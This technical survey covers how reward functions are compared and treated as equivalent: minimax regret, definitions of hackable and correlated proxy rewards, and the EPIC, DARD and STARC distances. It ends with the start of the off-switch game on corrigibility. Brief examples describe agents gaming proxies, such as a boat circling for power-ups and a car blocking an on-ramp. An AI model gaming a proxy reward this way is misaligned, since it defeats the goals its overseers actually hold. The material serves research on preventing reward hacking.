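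Sometimes an agent has to choose one policy without knowing which reward function is correct or which environment it will face. Under *minimax regret*, it chooses the policy whose largest regret across the possibilities is smallest. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) credits Xu and Mannor, and Regan and Boutilier, with proposing this criterion for imprecisely specified rewards. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) apply it to uncertain costs and transition probabilities, and note that it is appealing because it is robust without being too cautious.

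Here are the returns of three policies under two candidate reward functions, with the regrets in brackets.

| Candidate | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 (0) | 4 (6) | 0 (10) |
| Second | 5 (5) | 10 (0) | 0 (10) |

The largest regret is 5 for X, 6 for Y and 10 for Z, so minimising the largest regret selects X. Doubling the second reward function doubles the regrets in its row. The largest regret of X is then 10 and that of Y is still 6, so the choice changes to Y, although both reward functions still rank the policies as they did before. The choice also depends on scale if the agent can randomise, since it would choose X with probability 6/11 before the change and 3/8 after it.

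Shifting or shaping either row alone has no effect, and doubling both rows leaves X ahead. Only rescaling the rows separately changes the answer, as it does for POWER. Unlike with POWER, a single goal with large rewards can determine the result, because only the largest regret counts.

Dividing each row by its range makes the largest regret 0.5 for X and 0.6 for Y, so X wins however we rescale the rows. But adding a policy that nobody would choose can now change the winner. If we add a fourth policy that scores −50 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, the first row's range grows to 60, Y's regret there shrinks to 0.1, and Y wins.

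Researchers also use minimax regret to choose training environments. In *unsupervised environment design*, an adversary generates game levels for an agent to train on. An adversary that selects for low returns tends to find unsolvable levels. One that selects for high regret avoids them, as *No Regrets* (2024) points out, because the best policy does badly there too. Regret is also useful against an agent that has learned the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the adversary usually selected levels where a proxy goal and the true goal lead to different behaviour, and did so far more often than random sampling would. In a maze environment with cheese, every regret-based method learned the true goal when only 1% of the underlying levels were of this kind.

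These levels normally share one reward function, so their regrets are measured in the same unit. If a designer multiplied the rewards on some levels by ten, regret on those levels would also be ten times as large, and the adversary would favour them merely because of the scaling. It could keep favouring them indefinitely. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the agent has reached the best possible bound on its regret, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall further, and learning stagnates even though the agent could still improve on other levels.

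### Hackable pairs of rewards

Regret measures how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward function. *Reward hacking* is one way this happens, in which the agent scores well on a proxy and badly on the true reward. For example, the boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that needs no units at all. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' such that

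J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

In other words, some change of policy raises one score and lowers the other. We compare each score only with another score under the same reward function, so we can rescale, shift or shape either reward function separately without changing the result.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no two of the robot's eight possible choices of rooms show such a reversal.

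The second verdict, that the pair is unhackable, holds only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose it cleans the attic with probability 1/2 and does nothing else. Switching to this policy from cleaning only the kitchen raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5, so the pair is hackable once random policies are allowed.

Skalse and his co-authors prove that if the set contains all policies, including random ones, an unhackable pair must either be equivalent or include a *trivial* reward function, one that gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one of two policies. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, and take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. Under each reward function, any policy π scores the same as some coin toss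 between these two. Let the coin's probability of choosing the best policy be α under the first reward function and β under the second. If α and β differ, a coin with a probability halfway between them beats π under one reward function and loses to it under the other, so the pair would be hackable. Hence α = β for every policy, and the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

The number α is one minus the range-normalised regret of π, so a non-trivial pair is unhackable only if every policy has the same normalised regret under both reward functions. In the five-state environment, going to D has a normalised regret of 1/3. If we lower the reward at D from 1 to 0.5, the three courses keep their order, with scores of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, but the normalised regret of going to D rises to 2/3. A policy that goes to H and then chooses A or B with equal probability scores 0.75 under both reward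 functions. Going to D scores higher than this policy before the change and lower after it, so the pair is hackable. Lowering the reward at D by a thousandth would also make the pair hackable, but showing this would require a policy that chooses A and B with different probabilities.

Considering only good policies doesn't help much, because the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within some margin ε of the optimum. It also holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies. It fails for finite sets, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment. If such a set contains at least two policies that visit states and actions differently, then for every reward function there is a non-trivial one that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the reward function until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. In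 the five-state environment, lowering the reward at D to 0 does this, because going to D then ties with going to H and B.

Hackability passes every test for invariance, but almost any imperfect proxy counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change in the process.

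They suggest counting a reversal only if the true scores differ by more than some ε. This would make the definition depend on the reward's unit again. With ε = 1, a true loss of 0.5 doesn't count, but if we multiply the true reward by 3, the loss becomes 1.5 and does count. Stating ε as a fraction of the range would fix this, but it has the drawback described above. They also suggest measuring what share of policies the two reward functions put in a different order. This doesn't depend on the unit, but it requires a probability distribution over policies.

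### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from hopeless ones. Optimising the negative of the true reward leads to terrible results, but they would not call that hacking, because nobody would have considered it a proxy. In their view, designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective under the behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive in the usual way.

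Their definition has two parts. The first takes a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and samples the states and actions it visits, with later visits discounted. A proxy R̃ is *r-correlated* with the true reward R if r is positive and

r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ ],

where m̃ and m are the average rewards per step under the base policy and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The second part states that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if some policy that is optimal for it does so.

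The second part compares two returns under one reward function, so no equivalent change affects it. The first part subtracts each mean and divides by each standard deviation, so it survives rescaling and constant shifts, even if they differ between the reward functions, but it doesn't survive shaping.

In the five-state environment, the base policy chooses each of the two moves at S, and each of the two at H, with probability 1/2. With γ = 1/2, its discounted visits are 1/2 to S, 1/8 to H, 1/4 to D and 1/16 each to A and B. The true reward is the original one (1 at D, 3 at A and 0 elsewhere), and the proxy is that reward shaped with a potential at A and B.

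| Potential at A and B | Proxy at H | Proxy at D | Proxy at A | Proxy at B | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −0.18 |

Every proxy in the table is equivalent to the true reward. With a potential of 6, which is the value of A, the correlation is close to zero. With a potential of 10, the correlation is negative, so the reward no longer counts as a proxy, although an agent that optimises it behaves perfectly.

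The reverse mistake, accepting a proxy that ranks all policies in exactly the wrong order, is worse. Flipping every sign in the last row gives a proxy of −5 at H, −1 at D, 2 at A and 5 at B, which is a shaped version of the negated true reward. Its correlation with the true reward is +0.18, so it qualifies as a proxy. The best policy for it goes to B and earns a true return of 0, against 0.875 for the base policy, so the definition classifies this as reward hacking. Without the shaping, the correlation is −1 and the definition excludes the pair, as Laidlaw and colleagues intended.

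Shaping can change the correlation between two reward functions because it moves reward from one step to another, and correlation compares the functions step by step. Comparing the returns of whole paths would avoid this problem when there is one starting state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. All five proxies in the table would then have a correlation of 1, and the flipped one would have −1.

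With several starting states, each return has to be compared with the average return from the same start. This matters for language models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of responses and then train the language model on it. Laidlaw and colleagues treat a prompt as the state and a complete response as a single action, with γ = 0. Shaping then subtracts a number Φ(s) from the reward of every response to prompt s. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and for each the base model is equally likely to give a good response, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0. Subtracting 10 from the reward of both responses to the second prompt lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.1, but the good response is still better by 1 for each prompt.

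### What the correlation is for

The correlation also determines how far an agent may safely move away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy π that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits,

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

A gain is the policy's average reward per step minus that of the base policy. The term χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how much the two policies' visits differ and grows quickly when π often goes where the base policy rarely does. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent cannot be reward hacking. The paper therefore recommends maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). Multiplying the proxy by 10 also multiplies λ by 10, an adjustment AUP's designers had to make by hand, so the chosen policy stays the same.

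Shaping changes the recommendation. If the proxy is the true reward, then r = 1 and λ = 0, and the agent goes to H and then A. With the potential of 6, σ̃ is 1.32 and r is 0.06, so λ is also about 1.32. No policy in this environment can gain more than 0.79√χ², because the proxy gains equal the true gains and the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.79. The penalty outweighs every possible gain, so the agent should stay with the base policy. The theorem still holds for the shaped proxy, and following it does no harm, but it no longer helps the agent improve on the base policy.

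Correlating over whole paths instead of single steps would avoid this, and the proof would still work because it needs only a correlation and two probability distributions. But policies differ more in their paths than in the states they visit. For the policy that goes to H and then A, χ² is 1 if we count visits to states and 3 if we count paths, and in long tasks the difference can be very large. Correlating single steps gives a stronger guarantee when the proxy and the true reward are written in compatible ways.

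In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) choose the policy that does best under the worst reward function with a given correlation to the proxy. They show that the mean and standard deviation assumed for the true reward don't affect the choice. In five environments, their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The set of reward functions they guard against still depends on shaping. For example, the set for r = 0.95 includes a true reward whose correlation with the proxy is 0.95 but excludes an equivalent one whose correlation is 0.78.

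### The case for the correlation definition

The best argument for the definition is that it describes known cases well. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on simulators of traffic, a pandemic and patients with diabetes, on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a natural base policy, and optimising the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. In the traffic simulator, a car trained to raise average speed stopped permanently on the on-ramp, which kept the traffic behind it off the highway and let the cars already there drive fast.

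The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The fourth column uses the best χ² penalty for each environment.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 | 16% |
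| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – | – |

The raw numbers can't be compared between rows, because each environment has its own unit and zero. The last column can. It divides the improvement over the base policy by the improvement from training on the true reward, so it stays the same under every equivalent change. By this measure the penalty works very well for traffic and glucose, and recovers only a sixth of what was available in the pandemic simulator. (Training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy, which is how the tomato robot exceeds 100%.)

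The definition also fits the way people learn reward functions from data. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε, so an error of 10% of that variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. Unlike hackability, the definition distinguishes proxies that fail from proxies that are only imperfect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it as the less strict of the two definitions and proves that its method of correcting a proxy avoids hacking in this sense.

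Designers do add shaping to proxies, though nobody would use a potential of 10 just to manipulate a correlation coefficient. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) rewards a robot for its position to speed up learning, and relies on the theorem of Ng and his co-authors to ensure that this creates no second gap between the proxy and the true reward. The shaping can't change the ranking of policies or whether the proxy is hackable, but it can change the correlation. A designer who wants to use the correlation to set λ should therefore calculate it before adding the shaping, then apply the penalty with the same λ afterwards.

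## Measuring the distance between reward functions

The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use compares a proxy with the true reward one step at a time, so shaping can change it. Researchers who learn a reward function from human data face the same difficulty when measuring how close it is to the intended one. They usually train an agent on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the true one, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call the *rollout method* in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. This often takes a lot of computation, a bad score may come from a failed training run, and a good score applies only to the environment tested. For example, suppose a user ranks three states A, B, C, but the agent has learned the ranking A, C, B. The agent will still go to A and score well, but if A later becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite.

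Several researchers have therefore proposed ways to compute a distance directly from two reward functions, without training an agent.

### Why subtracting rewards fails

The simplest distance takes the difference between the two rewards for each possible move, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. In a task with one state and three actions, the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (10, 30, 50) are equivalent, because multiplying the first by 20 and adding 10 gives the second, but the distance between them is √(10² + 29² + 48²), or about 57. The rewards (0, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.01, 0) are only about 0.03 apart, although the best action under one is the worst under the other.

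Multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant moves it as far as one likes from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Shrinking both a reward function and its negative brings them as close together as one likes, even though they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that both can happen with any reward function that doesn't score all policies equally.

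A better measure would give equivalent reward functions a distance of zero. Such a measure is a *pseudometric*, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality like an ordinary distance, but can be zero for two different objects.

### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues' distance, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), takes two steps. The first replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same for all its shaped variants. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s by a random action and arriving in a random state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The standard, or *canonical*, version is

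C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

This is the original reward R shaped with the potential m and shifted by a constant. Shaping R beforehand with another potential Φ lowers m(s) by Φ(s), up to an additive constant. The terms γm(s') − m(s) therefore cancel the earlier shaping, and the last term cancels what remains of the constant.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over some distribution of moves, called the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into the *Pearson distance*:

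D = √(1 − ρ)/√2.

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, and 1 when the correlation is −1. Positive rescaling does not change the correlation, so the distance is invariant to rescaling as well as shaping, even when the two functions are shaped and rescaled differently.

In the one-state task, the canonical version subtracts the average reward. The rewards (0, 1, 2) become (−1, 0, 1), and the rewards (10, 30, 50) become (−20, 0, 20). Their correlation is 1, so the distance between them is 0. The tiny rewards and their reverse become (−0.01, 0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0, −0.01), which gives a distance of 1.

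Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If an agent behaves optimally for reward function B, its regret under reward function A is at most

16K × (size of A) × D / (1 − γ).

The number K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the moves that optimal agents make. If the distribution weights all moves equally, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. In the five-state environment with two actions per state, that is 50, and the bound is 1,600 times the product of D and the size of A. The gap between the best and worst returns there is 1.5, so the bound is uninformative unless D is below about 0.001. It still shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, and it holds in environments nobody has tested.

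No measure that has to work in every environment can give the reverse guarantee, that a large distance implies some regret. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that sends the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies then have the same return, so regret is always zero.

### Testing EPIC

One test of EPIC used an agent that accelerates left or right along a line to reach a target. EPIC gave distances below 0.001 for pairs of equivalent rewards. Two simpler measures did much worse. One searched for the closest member of a reward's equivalence class and gave a distance of 0.58 for an equivalent pair, because the search was inaccurate. It also took 31 hours for a set of comparisons that EPIC finished in under two.

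The other measure correlated the returns of whole episodes and gave 0.56 for an equivalent pair. Shaping could change the correlation because the episodes started in different places. If there are two starting states, shaping both rewards with a very large potential at one of those states pushes the correlation of their returns towards 1, whatever the rewards are, and using opposite potentials for the two rewards pushes it towards −1.

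Another test used a maze in which the agent has to get around a wall. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by several methods, measured their EPIC distance from the true reward, and trained new agents on them, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the new agents' true returns and the distances for three coverage distributions, taken from a policy that acts at random, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

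| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

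Agents trained on the true reward got returns of −5.2 and −6.6. For the four learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a good return in both mazes, and the choice of coverage distribution didn't change their order. The adversarial rewards come from Fu, Luo and Levine's method, which trains a policy alongside the reward. Those policies did well in the first maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so the rollout method could have given a good score to a reward function even though any agent trained on it from scratch would do badly.

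Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their distance measure, EPIC, fail. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random policy rarely visits that state and the expert almost never does, so with samples from either policy, EPIC places Mirage closer to the true reward than any learned reward. Yet agents trained on Mirage do about as badly as any in the table. Only a mixture of the two policies visits enough of the maze for EPIC to detect the difference. EPIC correctly ignores shaping and rescaling, but this doesn't prevent the error because it can only compare the rewards it samples.

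### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's averages include moves between every pair of states, even when no action connects them. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because such a move may become possible in another environment. But a learned reward function is unreliable on moves it has never seen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A neural network is likely to assign the wrong reward to that move, but EPIC still includes that reward in its averages.

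Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD), keeps the two steps but draws next states from a model of the environment, so the average reward for leaving s covers only states that the agent can reach from s. In simulations of navigation and of a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents significantly better than EPIC did when the rewards were learned. DARD can still include impossible moves, because one of its terms pairs a state that could follow s with a state that could follow s', and there may be no move between those two.

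The five-state environment shows how much this can matter. The first section tabulates the shaped reward by current state (0.5 in H, 2.5 in A and so on). These values match the shaping formula for every move the agent can make, but not for a jump from S to A, where the formula gives 0.5 and the table gives 0. No policy can make that jump, so the original and tabulated rewards are still equivalent. Yet with equal weight on all states and actions, and coverage of the possible moves, EPIC puts them 0.13 apart and DARD 0.08 apart. If the potential at A and B is 10 instead of 1, the distances grow to 0.70 and 0.58.

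The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the original reward and its negative both gain an extra 1,000 for jumping from D to A. The agent can't make this jump, so the two functions still reward opposite behaviour. But the 1,000 enters EPIC's averages and dominates them, so the distance is about 0.01.

Missing data can also distort reward distances. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. If the rewards for the rest are undefined, the averages for two states cover different sets of next states, and their potentials no longer cancel. The paper's *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* adds further averages to the canonical form to cope with this. In tests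 that included StarCraft II and medical records, it was better at matching rewards from the same agent and at separating rewards from different agents.

### STARC: remove everything that policies can't detect

Both errors in the five-state environment come from S'-redistribution, which keeps each action's expected reward the same but can change the rewards for impossible moves freely. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping. The *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC) distances of Skalse and colleagues remove both, in three steps:

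1. Replace each reward function with a canonical version that is the same for every function that differs from it only by shaping and S'-redistribution.
2. Divide the canonical version by its size, unless it is zero everywhere. This removes positive rescaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

STARC is a family of measures because each step allows some choice. The canonical version must be a linear function of the reward, and the size and the distance can each be one of many standard kinds. One convenient canonical version fixes a policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and computes

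C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')] − V(s),

where V is the value function of π under R. The first term is Q(s, a), so the formula gives the advantage of each action over the fixed policy. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, as the first section showed, and so does S'-redistribution, because the formula averages over next states. Unlike the optimal advantage, the advantage over a fixed policy is also a linear function of the reward, which the proofs need.

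In the five-state environment with a random policy, going from S to D has an advantage of 0.125 and going from S to H has −0.125. Going from H to A has an advantage of 1.5 and going from H to B has −1.5. These advantages are the same for the original reward and for all the shaped versions to which EPIC and DARD assign nonzero distances, so the STARC distance between any two of these rewards is zero. The two rewards in the pair with the extra 1,000 have exactly opposite advantages, and the distance between them is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

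STARC also measures how bad an imperfect proxy is. If we lower the reward at D from 1 to 0.9, the distance from the original is about 0.017, and if we lower it to 0.5, the distance is about 0.083. Both proxies are hackable under the previous section's definition, which doesn't measure how large the error is.

### Sound and complete distances

Skalse and colleagues set two standards for a distance d between reward functions R₁ and R₂. It is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

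J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

In other words, switching to a policy that R₂ prefers can lower the true return by at most U times the distance, where the loss is measured as a share of the range of true returns. The distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that some switch of this kind causes a loss of at least L times the distance, and if any two reward functions that each score all policies equally are at distance zero. A small value therefore guarantees low regret if the distance is sound, and a large value is a sign that regret can be high if it is complete.

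The proxy that lowers D to 0.5 gives the same value to going to D and to a random mixture of the other two courses. Under the true reward, D is worth 1 and the mixture 0.5, so switching from D to the mixture loses a third of the range. This is the largest loss for this proxy, and it is about four times the distance of 0.083. For the proxy that lowers D to 0.9, the largest loss is a fifteenth of the range, again about four times that proxy's distance.

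Every STARC distance is sound and complete. The proof of soundness starts with two standardised rewards that differ by at most ε on every move. Any policy's scores under the two rewards then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). So if one policy does at least as well as another under one reward, it can do worse under the other by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the size that step 2 divided out turns this bound into a share of the range of true returns.

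Completeness has a geometric proof. A policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each possible move, with later moves discounted. Its score is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that move, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If two standardised reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are far apart, their directions differ by at least some angle. The lists that policies can produce fill a solid region, so we can fit a small ball inside it. We can then find two points on opposite sides of the ball that have the same score under R₂ but whose scores under R₁ differ by an amount that grows with the angle.

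The same geometry gives a safe way to use an imperfect proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, then any policy change within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can't lower the true return. A designer who knows θ can therefore stop training when the next policy change would exceed that angle.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances that are both sound and complete are within a constant factor of each other. For some positive constants L and U, the largest possible loss, as a share of the range, is at least L times one distance and at most U times the other. The first distance is therefore at most U/L times the second, and the same argument holds with the two distances swapped. They conclude that STARC essentially settles how to measure the difference between reward functions.

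That conclusion seems too strong to me. The constants depend on the environment and can be large, and two distances that are always within a factor of ten of each other can still rank two learned rewards in opposite orders. Their notion of regret is also strict, as they acknowledge, because it covers a switch between any two policies, including pairs that no training run would visit.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete. It isn't sound because two functions can reward opposite behaviour and still have an arbitrarily small EPIC distance, as in the example with the reward of 1,000. The regret bound of Gleave and colleagues still holds in that example because it multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, which the 1,000 makes very large. EPIC isn't complete because it can assign a positive distance to functions that rank all policies the same way in every environment, such as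 the pair in the first section that swapped rewards of 1 and 0.1. DARD isn't complete either. Skalse and colleagues give an environment where the agent goes round three states in a fixed order whatever it does, so all policies are equally good. Yet two reward functions that differ only on impossible moves have a positive DARD distance there.

### How well STARC predicts regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the distance it gave and the regret of optimal policies.

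| Canonical version | Size and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Square root of summed squares | 0.778 |
| DARD | Square root of summed squares | 0.782 |
| STARC, advantage over a random policy | Square root of summed squares | 0.856 |
| STARC, advantage over a random policy | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |
| EPIC | Largest absolute value (weighted for size) | 0.052 |

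STARC's canonical version beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of size and distance. The last row shows how much those supposedly minor choices can matter, at least for measures without STARC's guarantees.

In continuous environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. In a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, the estimates ranked five reward functions sensibly, but the numbers were far off. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward was estimated at 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. The likely cause is that the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise always increases it. Such estimates can still rank candidate rewards, but using them in the soundness inequality would give a useless bound.

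Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC requires value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as training an agent, when the reason for comparing rewards directly was to avoid that computation. The objection has some merit in large environments. But STARC only has to evaluate one fixed policy, which can be chosen to make the calculation easy. Because it doesn't need to find a good policy, it also avoids the risk of mistaking a failed training run for a bad reward function.

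### Small average errors and large regret

People who train reward models usually measure the average error on a set of examples, but this average doesn't limit regret the way a sound distance does. Suppose a learned reward for the five-state environment is correct except at B, where it gives 10 instead of 0, and only one in a thousand training examples comes from B. The average error is 0.01, but an agent that optimises the learned reward goes to B and earns a true return of 0, the worst possible. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards, which weights all states and actions equally, is 0.99.

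A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the training data include every move. If each move makes up at least a thousandth of the data, an average error of 0.00001 means no single error exceeds 0.01. Scores are then off by at most 0.02 when γ is 1/2, and regret is at most 0.04. An average error of 0.01 allows a single error of 10, as happens at B. The rarer a move is in the data, the smaller the average error has to be, and in large environments most moves are very rare.

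STARC can't fix this by itself, because calculating the distance requires the true reward at B, where there is little data. It does show what a learning method would have to guarantee. Skalse and Abate used it to study methods that infer rewards from behaviour, and found that very mild mistakes in the assumed link between a person's preferences and actions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

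### When the environment changes

STARC treats S'-redistribution as harmless, which is true only while the dynamics stay the same. Wherever the dynamics change, an equivalent reward function can have any expected rewards, by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues mentioned in the first section.

The proof amounts to solving two equations for each action. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability during training, and the true reward is 2 either way. After deployment, the probability of X is 0.6. To keep the training average at 2 but make the new average −100, we need rewards x and y with

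0.5x + 0.5y = 2 and 0.6x + 0.4y = −100,

so x = −508 and y = 512. If the alternative is an action worth 1, an agent with either reward function takes the first action in training. After deployment, only the agent with the true reward still does.

This can still happen with a smaller change in the probabilities, but only if the rewards are larger. If the probability of X rises only to 0.51, x has to be −5,098 and y 5,102. The theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, but practical systems often do. If both rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the new average in the first case must stay between 0.4 and 3.6. A designer who knows that rewards are bounded and the dynamics have changed only slightly therefore has more protection than the theorem suggests. The bound doesn't give this protection when a previously impossible move becomes possible, because that move's reward could be anything within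 the allowed range.

Skalse and Abate restate the problem in terms of STARC. If the dynamics change in even one state, reward functions that were at distance 0 can end up at distance 1, the maximum. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided that actions affect where the agent goes. Shaping built for a discount factor γ₁ but used with γ₂ leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s') for arriving in s'. Since Φ can be any function of the state, so can this extra reward.

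EPIC is easier to defend than its lack of soundness suggests, because it does not depend on the environment's dynamics. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid, one with a path and one with a cliff beside it. When the agent moves reliably, the same policy is optimal for both. When it may slip, the optimal policy for the cliff reward takes a detour. EPIC assigns the two rewards a distance of 0.27 without needing to know whether the agent may slip. In the version that Skalse and colleagues prove, EPIC's regret bound also has a single constant that works for all dynamics.

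Skalse and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the new environment can compute STARC with its dynamics. That answers the objection for a planned move, such as from a simulator to a factory, as long as someone can sample from the factory. If the new environment is unknown, the rewards for moves that are impossible in the original one may matter, and a distance that ignores them treats too many reward functions as equivalent.

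### Comparing rankings instead of rewards

Another approach compares how two reward functions rank behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function's ranking of behaviours with a person's. Rescaling can't change a ranking, and the paper proves that shaping can't either if episodes never end and the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states.

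A ranking also contains less information than a distance. The proxy that lowers D to 0.5 leaves the order of the three courses unchanged, so comparing rankings would not reveal the possible loss of a third of the range.

A stricter distance than STARC would be zero only for reward functions that rank all policies the same way in every environment. In 2025 there was still no complete description of which changes to a reward function preserve this ranking in every environment, or of which changes preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

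## The off-switch game

We can measure how far a learned reward is from the intended one only if someone can write the intended one down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot whose designers can't do this. The robot aims to do what a human wants but isn't sure what that is, and the human can press its off switch. The paper examines whether such a robot would leave the switch working, which is one way to make corrigibility precise.

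### The incentive to defer

The robot can take a particular action without asking, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, deferring is worth E[πU], where E averages over the robot's beliefs. Acting is worth E[U], so the incentive to defer is

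Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0).

When Δ is negative, the robot either acts or switches itself off, whichever it expects to be better.

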